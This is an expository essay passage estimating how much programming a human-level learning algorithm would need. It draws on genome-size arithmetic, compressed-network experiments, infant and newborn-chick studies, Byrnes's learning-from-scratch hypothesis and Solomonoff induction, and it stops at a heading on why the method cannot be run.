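In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the physicist Michael Nielsen estimates how much genetic information makes people cleverer than apes. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, which comes to 250 million bits at two bits each. Nobody knows how much of the difference concerns the brain, so Nielsen assigns half of it to the brain for the sake of argument. This leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes.

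English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so Nielsen compares this to 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. He thinks a group of specialists could probably understand that much between them.

A 40-character line of code takes up 320 bits on a disk, so 16 megabytes would store about 390,000 lines. But code, like English, is repetitive. If each character of code carries about one bit of information, as in English, the same amount of information would fill about 3 million lines. The table applies both conversions to each estimate.

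| What one counts | Megabytes | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| The whole genome | 775 | 19 million to 155 million |
| DNA that changes unusually slowly in mammals | 83 | 2 million to 17 million |
| Nielsen's estimate | 16 | 0.4 million to 3 million |

All of these are much longer than Karpathy's nanochat, which has 8,000 lines. But the core of the Linux operating system has about 40 million lines, so 83 megabytes is an ordinary size for a large software project.

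As an estimate of programmer effort, Nielsen's figure of 16 megabytes leaves out some of the work. It describes how to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one, and a programmer doesn't have a chimpanzee's brain to start from. Nielsen accepts that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie in what they share with people, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the part unique to humans. Even if he is right, that part only works with the rest, so 83 megabytes is a safer figure.

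The count of 125 million differences is also less reliable than it looks. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) included the highly repetitive DNA that earlier comparisons had left out, and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another ape's. The low end alone is about 390 million base pairs, three times Nielsen's figure. But much of this DNA is repeated, and an instruction to copy a stretch a thousand times is hardly longer than an instruction to copy it once.

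Other evidence suggests that Nielsen's figure is too high. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) think that only a small fraction of the mutations separating humans from chimpanzees contribute much to human traits. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, they report 1,596 regions that changed especially fast in human ancestors, covering 1.7 million bases, or about 0.4 megabytes. This total leaves out any important changes in DNA that changed slowly, and it includes some regions that changed fast simply because they mutate more easily. Nielsen's 16 megabytes could plausibly be several times too low or ten times too high.

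### Growing a large network from a small one

A short rule can produce a large network. If every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, the result is a grid of any size, but a grid can't do much. It is less obvious that a short set of rules can produce a large network that already has a skill, like the one that lets a spider build a web soon after hatching.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper from Zador's group. They used a small artificial network as the "genome" of a large one. In their first experiment, every neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons filled in the weights of the large network.

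In each round, the researchers first trained the large network briefly on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and then trained the small network to reproduce the large network's weights. The small network had too few numbers of its own to reproduce them all exactly, so it produced an approximation. The researchers used this approximation as the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, they used the small network to generate the large network's weights one last time and tested the large network without further training.

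| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on each task. For the result in the first row, the researchers compressed 636,010 numbers into 1,973. When they shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to the level of guessing, so the network's success depended on which neurons were connected and how strongly.

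The method also worked on tasks in which a network learns from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights played almost as well as a trained one after being compressed about 3,500-fold. A network that made a simulated cheetah run was harder to compress. At 4.9-fold compression, it did nearly as well on its first attempt as a trained network, and its performance declined modestly as compression increased.

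These results make it more believable that a small genome could give a large brain useful abilities at birth. The brain would need much more compression, about half-a-million-fold if one compares the whole genome with the full list of connections. But larger networks may be easier to compress. Ten binary digits are enough to label about a thousand neurons, and 33 are enough for more than eight billion, so the labels lengthen very slowly as the network grows. The smallest possible generator also grows slowly, although nobody has shown that a generator that small could preserve human abilities.

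The experiments provide less evidence about learning. The network compressed for photographs started with a higher score than an ordinary one, but then improved at the same rate. Starting from a network compressed for handwritten digits didn't help with recognising clothes, and slowed learning slightly. But when the researchers went from photographs to house numbers, starting from the compressed network worked as well as copying all of the original weights, and cut the training from about twenty passes through the data to one. So compression can keep something useful for other tasks if the original task is rich enough.

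The small networks also didn't contain the training procedure or the overall layout of each large network, which Shuvaev and colleagues supplied themselves. The 1,973 numbers specify the ability to read digits, but not a learner that could acquire that ability from nothing.

Zador and the optimists about simple learning algorithms draw nearly opposite lessons from the genome's size. Zador thinks animals rely mainly on innate structure and aren't especially good at learning. On his view, the genome is small because evolution has compressed a great deal of innate ability into it. The arithmetic fits both views, because the 83 megabytes would have to cover both the learning algorithm and the innate structure, and the total doesn't show how much goes to each.

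### What the cell, the womb and the world add

One could object that some of the brain's instructions must be in the egg or the mother's body instead of the genome, because DNA does nothing by itself. A fertilised egg already contains machinery that reads genes and makes proteins, and a mother's body keeps the embryo alive. The genome might be short only because the cell already contains so much information, just as the title of *Hamlet* is enough only for someone who already knows the play.

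The usual reply is that the genome also contains the instructions for building cells and wombs, so the count already includes them. Zador uses the cloned sheep Dolly to illustrate that almost everything an animal inherits is in its genome. Scientists made Dolly by putting the nucleus of a cell from one breed of sheep into an egg from another breed, and she looked like the breed that supplied the nucleus. This is good evidence about what makes one sheep different from another, but weaker evidence about whatever all sheep eggs have in common, because the experiment left that in place.

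Parents might also pass on *epigenetic* information, chemical marks that affect which genes a cell uses. The best-known marks can occur at about 28 million places in the human genome. Even if each place carried one useful bit from parent to child, these marks would add only 3.5 megabytes, and mammals erase most of them early in development.

Chemistry is a harder problem for the argument, because the genome is a short program for a cell and the argument needs one for a computer. A gene specifies the order of a protein's parts, and physics then folds the protein into shape without any extra DNA. A computer program would need extra instructions to simulate this. The laws of physics are short, so a program that simulated a growing embryo might still not be much longer than the genome, but running it would take far too much computation. Programmers would instead have to write something that does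 the same job as the finished brain. Artificial networks show that a machine can learn without simulating any proteins, but there is no guarantee that the program programmers need would be as short as the genome.

Another objection is that development creates structure that isn't in the genes. Von der Malsburg and colleagues argue that genes and experience together can't account for the brain, and that self-organisation accounts for the rest. One of their examples is the nerve fibres from the eye, which arrive in the brain in more or less random order. Activity in the fibres changes the strength of their connections, which changes the activity, and so on until neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. The genes therefore don't have to specify where each fibre goes.

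This explains how the genome can be so small, but the instructions are still just as short. The same paper gives the example of a Julia set, a shape with infinitely fine detail that comes from a very short formula. Similarly, a few rules about how activity changes connections could generate an enormous amount of orderly wiring. The $3.3 \times 10^{15}$ bits are the raw size of a list, and the shortest description of the brain could be millions of times smaller.

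Chance also adds some of the detail. *Lost in translation* concludes from the gap between the genome and the brain that much of the brain's functional architecture must vary from person to person. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because one short rule could produce the same large pattern in every brain. But if wiring does differ by chance, and people with different wiring all learn to talk, a programmer doesn't need to copy those details. A program can use random numbers instead, as neural network code already does to set the starting weights. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes brain development as following orderly rules rather than a look-up table.

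Experience adds information that no rule in the genome could generate, such as the capital of Peru. The argument assumes an ordinary upbringing, so it puts no limit on how much experience the learner needs. Von der Malsburg and colleagues cite an estimate that people store only one or two bits per second in permanent memory, or a few billion bits in a long life. If that is right, a lifetime of memories takes up about as much space as the genome. But a person has to take in far more than that to know what is worth keeping. Zador thinks that people owe their success mainly to culture, which lets them pass on knowledge that doesn't have to fit in DNA.

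### What the genome contains besides a learner

The learning machinery must be smaller than the whole genome, which also has to build a liver, an immune system and skin. Even some of the instructions for the brain have little to do with learning, such as those that determine which muscles contract when a person vomits. The shortest set of instructions that works also can't be longer than the genome. Repeats make up more than half of most ape chromosomes, by Yoo and colleagues' count, so there is plenty of room to shorten it. The objections that the genome does more than build learning machinery, and that its raw size isn't its description length, therefore help the argument that the machinery is small.

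Even so, it might not be easy to cut the genome down to the part that matters. Di and colleagues found that the 5% of noncoding DNA that is most conserved across species contains less than a fifth of the harmful noncoding mutations. The rest are spread over DNA that looks much less important when species are compared. Biologists therefore have a better idea of how much functional DNA there is than of exactly where it is, let alone which parts of it are involved in learning.

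A more serious worry is that short instructions can be very hard to understand. Programmers usually write far more than they need to, with descriptive names, comments and separate parts for separate jobs. Compressing such a program makes it shorter but also makes it look more like noise. Evolution did not select for readable instructions for the brain, and one stretch of DNA can affect many parts of the body. So a megabyte of DNA might contain more distinct ideas than a megabyte of tidy Python, and those ideas might be much harder to separate.

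The best reply is that programmers don't have to read or translate the genome. They only need to find a learner that works as well, possibly by quite different methods. Researchers developed the transformer, for example, without studying DNA. But if programmers don't copy the brain, the genome shows only that a compact learner exists, not how to write a different one.

### How much effort is 83 megabytes?

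At Turing's rate of a thousand bits a day, writing 83 megabytes of instructions would take about 1,800 person-years, slightly less than Lenat's team spent on Cyc. This assumes that the programmers already know what to write. There are $2^{664{,}000{,}000}$ possible files of that length, a number with about 200 million digits. Many of them would work, since genomes vary from person to person, but nearly all would do nothing useful, and evolution took billions of years to find ones that work.

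The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues show, on a small scale, the same difference between how long something is to write out and how much work it takes to find. Anyone could copy out the 1,973 numbers for recognising digits in a few hours, but finding them took 500 rounds of training with 10,000 images each, and a large network had to learn the task first.

The genome does support one important part of the case for a bounded effort. It has hardly changed since people began farming, and people needed no additions to it to learn about algebra or rocket engines. If we measure effort by the length of the instructions instead of by work, the genome corresponds to a fixed $F$ and no $m_k$ in the formula for total effort.

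## How much must be built in before learning can start?

The size of the genome doesn't show how much of it encodes a general learner and how much encodes built-in knowledge. The difference matters because programmers might have to write out a long list of built-in knowledge about objects, people, places and numbers. *Nativists* think people learn so well only because they start with a good deal of such knowledge. If they are right, a learning algorithm without it would need far more experience than a child gets, or might never reach the human level.

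### What infants expect to see

Psychologists infer what a five-month-old expects from how long it looks at a scene. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that they repeat one scene until the infant loses interest, then show a scene that differs in one respect. If the infant looks for longer again, it has probably noticed the difference.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. Once the infants grew bored, the experimenters put a box behind the screen. Sometimes the screen stopped where it would hit the box, and sometimes it swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored of that motion. They apparently expected the hidden box to be solid and still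 there. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a hand placing a second doll behind a screen that already hid one. They looked longer if the screen then dropped to show only one doll than if it showed two.

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) argues from research on infants, adults and animals that people have six early systems of *core knowledge*. *Six systems of core knowledge, after Spelke* lists them as objects, agents, persons, places, forms and number. Each system works automatically, covers one domain, and consists of a few abstract ideas with little detail. For example, core knowledge includes the idea that objects don't blink in and out of existence, but nothing specific to cups. Infants expect agents to have goals and to move towards them efficiently, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*.

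Looking times show what infants expect, but not where the expectation came from. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. At that rate, Wynn's infants had nearly seven million seconds to notice how objects behave. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in each child. Some of the evidence on newborns is also disputed. Two well-known books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but newborns also do this in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so it may not be imitation.

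### Animals that have no time to learn

Many animals have much less time to learn than a human infant. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, bases his case for innate structure on examples like these, including deer mice. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

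Zador also explains why evolution would favour built-in skill. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the species that starts at 98% will outcompete its rival, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner.

Animals may have much more built in than a learner strictly needs, because many must function soon after birth to survive. Predators would kill a foal that couldn't stand for its first month. Machines don't face this pressure, since a network that is useless for its first month of training only uses electricity.

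But the right wiring can also make learning faster. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*, a student of Zador's gave a simulated worm about two dozen artificial neurons, wired like those in the worm *C. elegans*. It learned to swim much faster than without that wiring. Zador thinks that human intelligence is a specialised set of abilities, so a machine would need a similar structure to match it. Similarly, Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, but may be better at learning what matters in the human world. For example, babies only minutes old prefer blobs arranged like a face to other patterns.

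### Minsky's many mechanisms and Marcus's missing structure

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that no single principle explained intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of different simple processes. He later cited anatomical evidence to argue that the brain has hundreds of regions with significantly different designs, many of which are known to do different jobs. If he was right, programmers might have to write hundreds of mechanisms and also work out how to make them work together.

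Nielsen, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, adds some evidence for Minsky's view, such as the fact that every culture has pronouns, verbs, swear words, music and dance. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because one law of gravity explains the very different motions of comets, planets and stars. Different brain regions could likewise result from a few undiscovered principles.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who later wrote with Lenat about Cyc, wants AI systems to start with more structure, though not with hundreds of separate mechanisms. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives a small example. Suppose that a network has to learn from four pairs:

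| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 0010 |
| 1000 | 1000 |
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |

In the training examples, the output copies the input, and the last digit is always 0. Given the new input 1111, people see at once that the rule is to copy, and they answer 1111. A standard simple network usually outputs 1110, because nothing in its design makes it apply what it has learned about the other digits to the last one.

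Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit knowledge, methods of reasoning and an internal model that it keeps up to date, combined with the learning that neural networks already do well. He also cites failures of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. For example, given a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen.

Later language models can answer such questions without a hand-written module for counting. The improvement came mostly from larger networks, more text and more training, so Marcus was too pessimistic about what a general learner could pick up from data. Nativists can still argue that the text was written by people who already had core knowledge, so a model trained on it benefits from that knowledge indirectly. To test this, researchers need learners that get the same raw experience as a young animal.

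### A brain in two parts

Byrnes accepts that evolution built a lot into the brain, but he thinks most of it lies outside the parts that learn. He hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume *learns from scratch*, meaning that its output is initially no more useful to the animal than random output. This includes the cortex, the striatum below it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The other parts, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, are mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus. They work from birth, producing reflexes and determining what counts as a reward.

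Learning from scratch differs from starting as a blank slate because the genome still has to supply rules for changing connections, rules for producing output, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns and when it stops. These could be complicated. Byrnes says that even a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would count as learning from scratch. The more important claim for programmers is *cortical uniformity*, that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes the alternative, that cortical regions do fundamentally different things, all of which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

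Part of Byrnes's case for learning from scratch comes from the cerebellum. It has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain, which seem to mix incoming signals in locally random combinations. Other parts of the brain can't be wired in advance to interpret a random mixture, so whatever receives these signals has to learn how to use them. Byrnes also points out that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and that people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job. This suggests that a learner needs only some of the brain's complexity.

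The steering subsystem could explain how animals with similar cortex learn different things. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns. Humans attend to faces and voices, partly because a structure in the brainstem detects them before the cortex has learned what a face is. A learner could then use what it has already learned to learn more. In a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, a system starts with a simple detector for one thing setting another in motion. Whatever does the moving is probably a hand, so the system can learn to recognize hands. If it can also detect faces, it can then learn where people are looking, because people tend to look at their hands as they use them. Programmers would have to write only the two detectors, rather than everything a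 child knows about hands and eyes.

Recent cell atlases, made by sorting millions of cells from mouse brains by which genes were active in each, fit this division quite well. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, report that most of the variety in neurons is in deeper areas such as the brainstem and hypothalamus. Biologists once expected the cortex to have the greatest variety, perhaps 1,000 types by one estimate. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons than the deeper areas but largely repeat the same types, with modest local variations. Chen and Macosko compare the deeper areas to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where programmers have to write out every special case. Swallowing, for example, involves dozens of muscles and needs constant checks on breathing.

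This is good news for programmers if their AI doesn't need to control bodily functions such as swallowing. The atlases make a uniform cortex more plausible, but a count of cell types doesn't show how simple the cortex's algorithm is. Two areas with the same cell types could connect them differently, just as two different programs can use the same commands.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

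If the cortex is uniform, an area that normally handles sound should be able to learn to handle sight. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that passes sound to the auditory cortex. The group published the results in two papers in *Nature* in April 2000.

In one paper, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur examined the neurons. In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle, and neurons tuned to similar angles sit together, forming a map. The rewired auditory cortex developed such neurons and a similar but less orderly map. In the other paper, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested behaviour. They trained ferrets to respond in one way to light and in another to sound, then showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets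 gave the response they had learned for light. They could also tell striped patterns apart, but less finely than with normal vision.

These tests measured only crude vision, and as Nielsen says, nobody can ask the ferrets whether they learned to see. The results are strong evidence that input shapes what an area of cortex does. They are weaker evidence that one algorithm would be enough for everything, because the experiment involved only sight and hearing, not planning or language. The less orderly map could also mean that the visual cortex has some useful settings that the auditory cortex lacks.

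### Convolution, a prior in one line

Engineers have found that one piece of built-in structure, *convolution*, helps a great deal. It applies the same small detector at every position in an image, which builds into the network the regularity that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph.

Take a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in all, and a layer with one unit for each position. If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer has $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million, weights. A programmer can restrict each unit to the three-by-three square of pixels around it, which leaves $9 \times 4{,}096 = 36{,}864$ weights (ignoring the edges). The programmer can then make all the units share the same nine weights. This gives

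$$16{,}777{,}216 \;\rightarrow\; 36{,}864 \;\rightarrow\; 9.$$

In PyTorch, a widely used library, the programmer makes the change in one line by replacing `nn.Linear(4096, 4096)` with `nn.Conv2d(1, 1, 3, padding=1)`. Real networks stack many such detectors in layers, but the principle is the same.

The network needs less data because it shares weights across positions. Once the nine weights learn to detect an edge in one corner, they can detect it everywhere, whereas the fully connected layer needs examples of edges in every position. Sharing would also solve Marcus's puzzle, because a network that had to use the same weights for all four digits would learn copying from the first three and apply it to the last.

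Convolution contains no facts about cats or any other object, and it is a much smaller addition than Spelke's core knowledge. People still had to invent it, drawing partly on studies of how neurons in the visual cortex respond to small parts of a scene.

Networks can learn to recognize images without the prior built into convolutional networks if they get enough data. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into squares and fed them to a transformer, which had to learn how the squares relate to each other. When trained on about 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. Here the prior, which takes one line of code, was worth roughly ten to two hundred times as much data. A missing prior therefore doesn't have to prevent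 learning, but it can greatly increase the amount of data needed.

### Chicks and networks with the same experience

Comparing how much data animals and neural networks need to learn is hard when the animal has seen a whole world and the network has seen photographs from the internet. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids this problem by controlling what newborn chicks see. In one study, chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, turning through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so in the second week the laboratory tested whether each chick would stay near its own object or an unfamiliar one on the opposite wall. The chicks recognised their own object from all 11 of the new viewpoint ranges tested.

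Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a camera around it to collect images of what a chick would see. They trained transformers on 80,000 of these images for each of the four versions of the chamber. Without labels, the networks learned to give similar internal descriptions to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, and different descriptions to other images. All but the smallest transformer did as well as the chicks or better. Convolutional networks did 7.3% better than these transformers, possibly because of their extra prior. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) had already found that convolutional networks could match chicks.

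The networks and the chicks had roughly comparable amounts of experience. At ten images per second, 80,000 images would take a little over two hours to see, but the networks went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million viewings. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images in its first day, so a chick would take in about three million in a week.

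However, the networks had help from labels, which the chicks didn't. To get an answer out of each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 11,000 labelled pictures of the two objects. In the main test, these pictures covered all but one of the viewpoint ranges. With labels from only one range, the transformers did about as well as the chicks. A version with no labels still beat chance.

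Recognising an object is easier than expecting it to still exist when it is out of sight. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues first raised eight chicks in a world where nothing ever passed behind anything else. When the chicks' object later went behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near the screen hiding it.

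The researchers then raised four chicks in an impossible world, where whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. This was just as predictable as normal movement, so a flexible learner should have learned the pattern. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones. When the object stayed hidden, all four still went to the screen where they had seen it disappear, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. The group was small, but each chick completed many trials and the individual results were clear.

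This is some of the best evidence for nativism, because the chicks kept an expectation that all their visual experience contradicted. But they may have had an earlier kind of experience. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of activity sweep across its retinas. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much like an object. Wood and colleagues suggest that the brain learns from these waves and then stops changing some of what it has learned.

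In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea. They trained small transformers on up to 160,000 frames of simulated chick retinal waves, again by grouping frames from the same 300 milliseconds. Before training, the networks had none of three features found in newborn visual systems. Afterwards, their early layers were sensitive to the angles of edges, and their later layers were more sensitive to shape than to colour and took in wider areas of the image. A convolutional network couldn't have been used for this test because its design already includes some of that structure.

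So an animal can be born with knowledge that its genes never describe directly. The genes would need to specify a learner and a source of practice patterns. A programmer may need much less code for a wave simulator than for a hand-written theory of edges and shapes. The researchers did give the transformers some help, though. They cut each image into squares, which keeps neighbouring pixels together, and used a learning rule that treated pictures close together in time as belonging together. The three tests also didn't include object permanence. It would be interesting to put the trained networks in the impossible world. If they learned the swap that the chicks ignored, programmers would have to add something, perhaps only a rule that freezes early layers at the right time.

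### Learning from a child's head camera

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video recorded over two years by a camera on one child's head. The networks had no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects. On average, the best ones reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They were worse at separating objects from their surroundings, an ability that nativists would expect to need built-in help.

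Vong and colleagues, including Lake, added language in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They trained a network to match video images with what adults were saying, using 61 hours of recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the time the child was awake. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examined individual units inside this network. Some responded to kinds of object whose names weren't in its training data, and using these units directly improved the network's recognition.

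These networks did well with so little video, but they still fall far short of a two-year-old. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child also hears, touches and chooses where to look, while the networks get only a small sample of what someone else saw.

Starting with concepts that infants acquire early can greatly reduce the data needed for later learning. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compared a network that started with such concepts to one that started without them. Both were trained on short sequences of pictures, half with animate actors and half with inanimate ones. After 320 examples, the network with the concepts was perfectly accurate, including with new target objects, while the other was about 80% accurate. Four times as many examples raised the second network's accuracy only to 87%. This shows that having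 the concepts first helps later learning, but not that a programmer has to write them, since infants may have learned them too.

### How much would somebody have to write?

The smallest estimate, a few kilobytes, is for the cortex alone. Byrnes gave it as a "wild guess", with very low confidence, in the online exchange about measuring programmer effort. The estimate assumes that the programmer already knows the cortex's core algorithm. To imitate the whole cortex, the programmer would then mainly need a list of which regions connect to which, and the settings for each region, such as when it should stop learning.

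A simple calculation gives a similar figure. One map of the human cortex has 180 areas. A table with one bit for every possible connection from one area to another has $180^2 = 32{,}400$ bits, or about 4 kilobytes. Ten one-byte settings per area would add 1.8 kilobytes. If there are several types of connection, the table might be a few times larger, but it would still fit in a short document. Byrnes thinks programmers could copy much of it from the neuroscience literature. This estimate leaves out the core algorithm, which nobody has worked out yet.

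The code for the steering subsystem could be much longer. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects it to send hundreds to thousands of different training signals. At 100 lines of code each, 1,000 signals would take 100,000 lines. A machine that only has to understand the world could probably do without most of these signals, including those for thirst and goosebumps. It might still need curiosity and some interest in what people say and do. Byrnes adds that programmers who want an AI with good motives might have to do a lot of work on its rewards.

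Nativists rarely count lines, but their lists give some idea of the scale. Spelke has six systems. In a 2018 essay, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus proposed ten kinds of built-in machinery, including ways to represent objects, causes and sets, and the sort of position-independence that convolution provides. If Minsky was right, there could be hundreds of items. Nielsen, who hopes for a simple algorithm, doubts that anyone will fit AI into a thousand lines. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each item takes 10,000 lines:

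| What programmers would build in | Lines of code at 10,000 per item |
|---|---|
| Spelke's six systems | 60,000 |
| Marcus's ten kinds of machinery | 100,000 |
| 500 separate mechanisms, on Minsky's view | 5 million |

Even the last figure is only an eighth of the length of the Linux core. Making such code work with raw experience is harder. A video game has rules that keep objects solid and in existence when they are out of view, but a programmer defined those objects, whereas a child has to find them in a changing pattern of light. Yudkowsky complained that Cyc had a similar weakness.

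The nativists' lists also don't grow with each new subject, because people use the same core knowledge of objects and numbers in all of them. The lists therefore add only to the fixed programming effort $F$. If the nativists are right, programmers could have much more to build before learning can start, but the amount would still be finite.

To find out which estimate is closest, researchers could train a general learner on simulated retinal waves, then on as much video and sound as a five-month-old has seen and heard, and test it with Baillargeon's drawbridge and Wynn's dolls. If it reacted as infants do, programmers wouldn't need to build in the knowledge those tests measure. If it failed, researchers could add one piece of structure at a time and record how much code each piece took and how much experience it saved, as engineers have done with convolution. Neuroscientists could help by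 finding out whether the brainstem or the cortex produces each newborn behaviour. If a newborn's cortex produced useful behaviour that it hadn't learned, even in the womb, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

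## What can be proved about short programs that learn?

Mathematicians can prove things about every possible learner, including ones nobody has built, whereas experiments with infants, chicks and neural networks test one learner at a time. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a very short method that learns to predict anything a computer program could generate. Later theorems seem to show that short programs can't learn much. Both kinds of result are correct, but under different assumptions about the world and about how much computing the learner can do.

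### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a learner sees a string of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and has to give the probability that the next one will be a 1. Computers store text, sound and video as bits, so almost any kind of experience fits this form. Solomonoff's method works like this:

1. List every possible program in some fixed programming language.
2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the data so far.
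3. Give each of these a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits.
4. Add up the weight of the programs that print a 1 next and the weight of those that print a 0. The two totals give the odds.

When the next symbol arrives, the learner drops the programs that got it wrong and takes a new vote among the rest. A program's weight in the vote is the chance of writing that program by flipping a coin for every bit, so each extra bit of length halves the weight.

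Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only three programs fit. (The lengths are invented, and in reality infinitely many programs would fit.)

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 10 bits | 128 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1s forever | 16 bits | 2 | 1 |
| Print 01 three times, then 0s forever | 17 bits | 1 | 0 |

The two programs that print a 0 next have 129 of the 131 units of weight, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 98.5%. If a 1 comes instead, the learner drops both and relies on the remaining one. The method's only prior is a preference for short programs, and the learner can still come to rely on a long program if the shorter ones fail.

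The method also works when the data involve chance. If the data come from a biased coin, many of the surviving programs will combine a short description of the bias with a list of the flips so far. The proportion of these programs that predict heads on the next flip will roughly match the coin's probability of heads.

### A limit on the errors

Call the process that generates the data $\mu$, and let $K(\mu)$ be its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At step $t$, let $\mu_t$ be the true probability of a 1 and $M_t$ the probability that Solomonoff's method gives. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the total expected squared error. In modern notation it is

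$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu) \approx 0.35\, K(\mu).$$

The reason is easiest to see when chance plays no part. At the start, the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. The true program has a weight of $2^{-K}$ and keeps it because it always fits the data. Suppose the learner guesses whichever symbol is predicted by the programs with more total weight. Each wrong guess then removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after $m$ mistakes at most $2^{-m}$ is left. That remainder still includes the true program's $2^{-K}$, so $m$ can't be larger than $K$. If the process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, no matter how many guesses it makes in total.

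If a process involves chance and can be described in 1,000 bits, the total squared error of Solomonoff's method is at most about 347. For a process that takes a billion bits to describe, the limit is about 347 million. Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 400 trillion bits of text. If a billion bits could describe the process behind all that text, Solomonoff's method would have an average squared error of less than a millionth per bit. Nobody knows how many bits that description would actually take. The formula limits only the total error, so some errors may come very late, in situations that the learner seldom meets.

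The learner's code is the same length in both cases. The learner makes more mistakes in a more complicated world, but programmers don't have to write anything more. In the formula for total effort, $F$ is perhaps a page of code and every $m_k$ is zero. So the world's complexity alone doesn't imply that a program that learns about it must also be complex.

Somebody has to choose the programming language, and this choice affects which programs are short. But a translator program of fixed length lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other. If the translator takes 100,000 bits, a poor choice of language adds at most about 35,000 to the limit on total squared error, regardless of the number of domains.

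### Why nobody can run it

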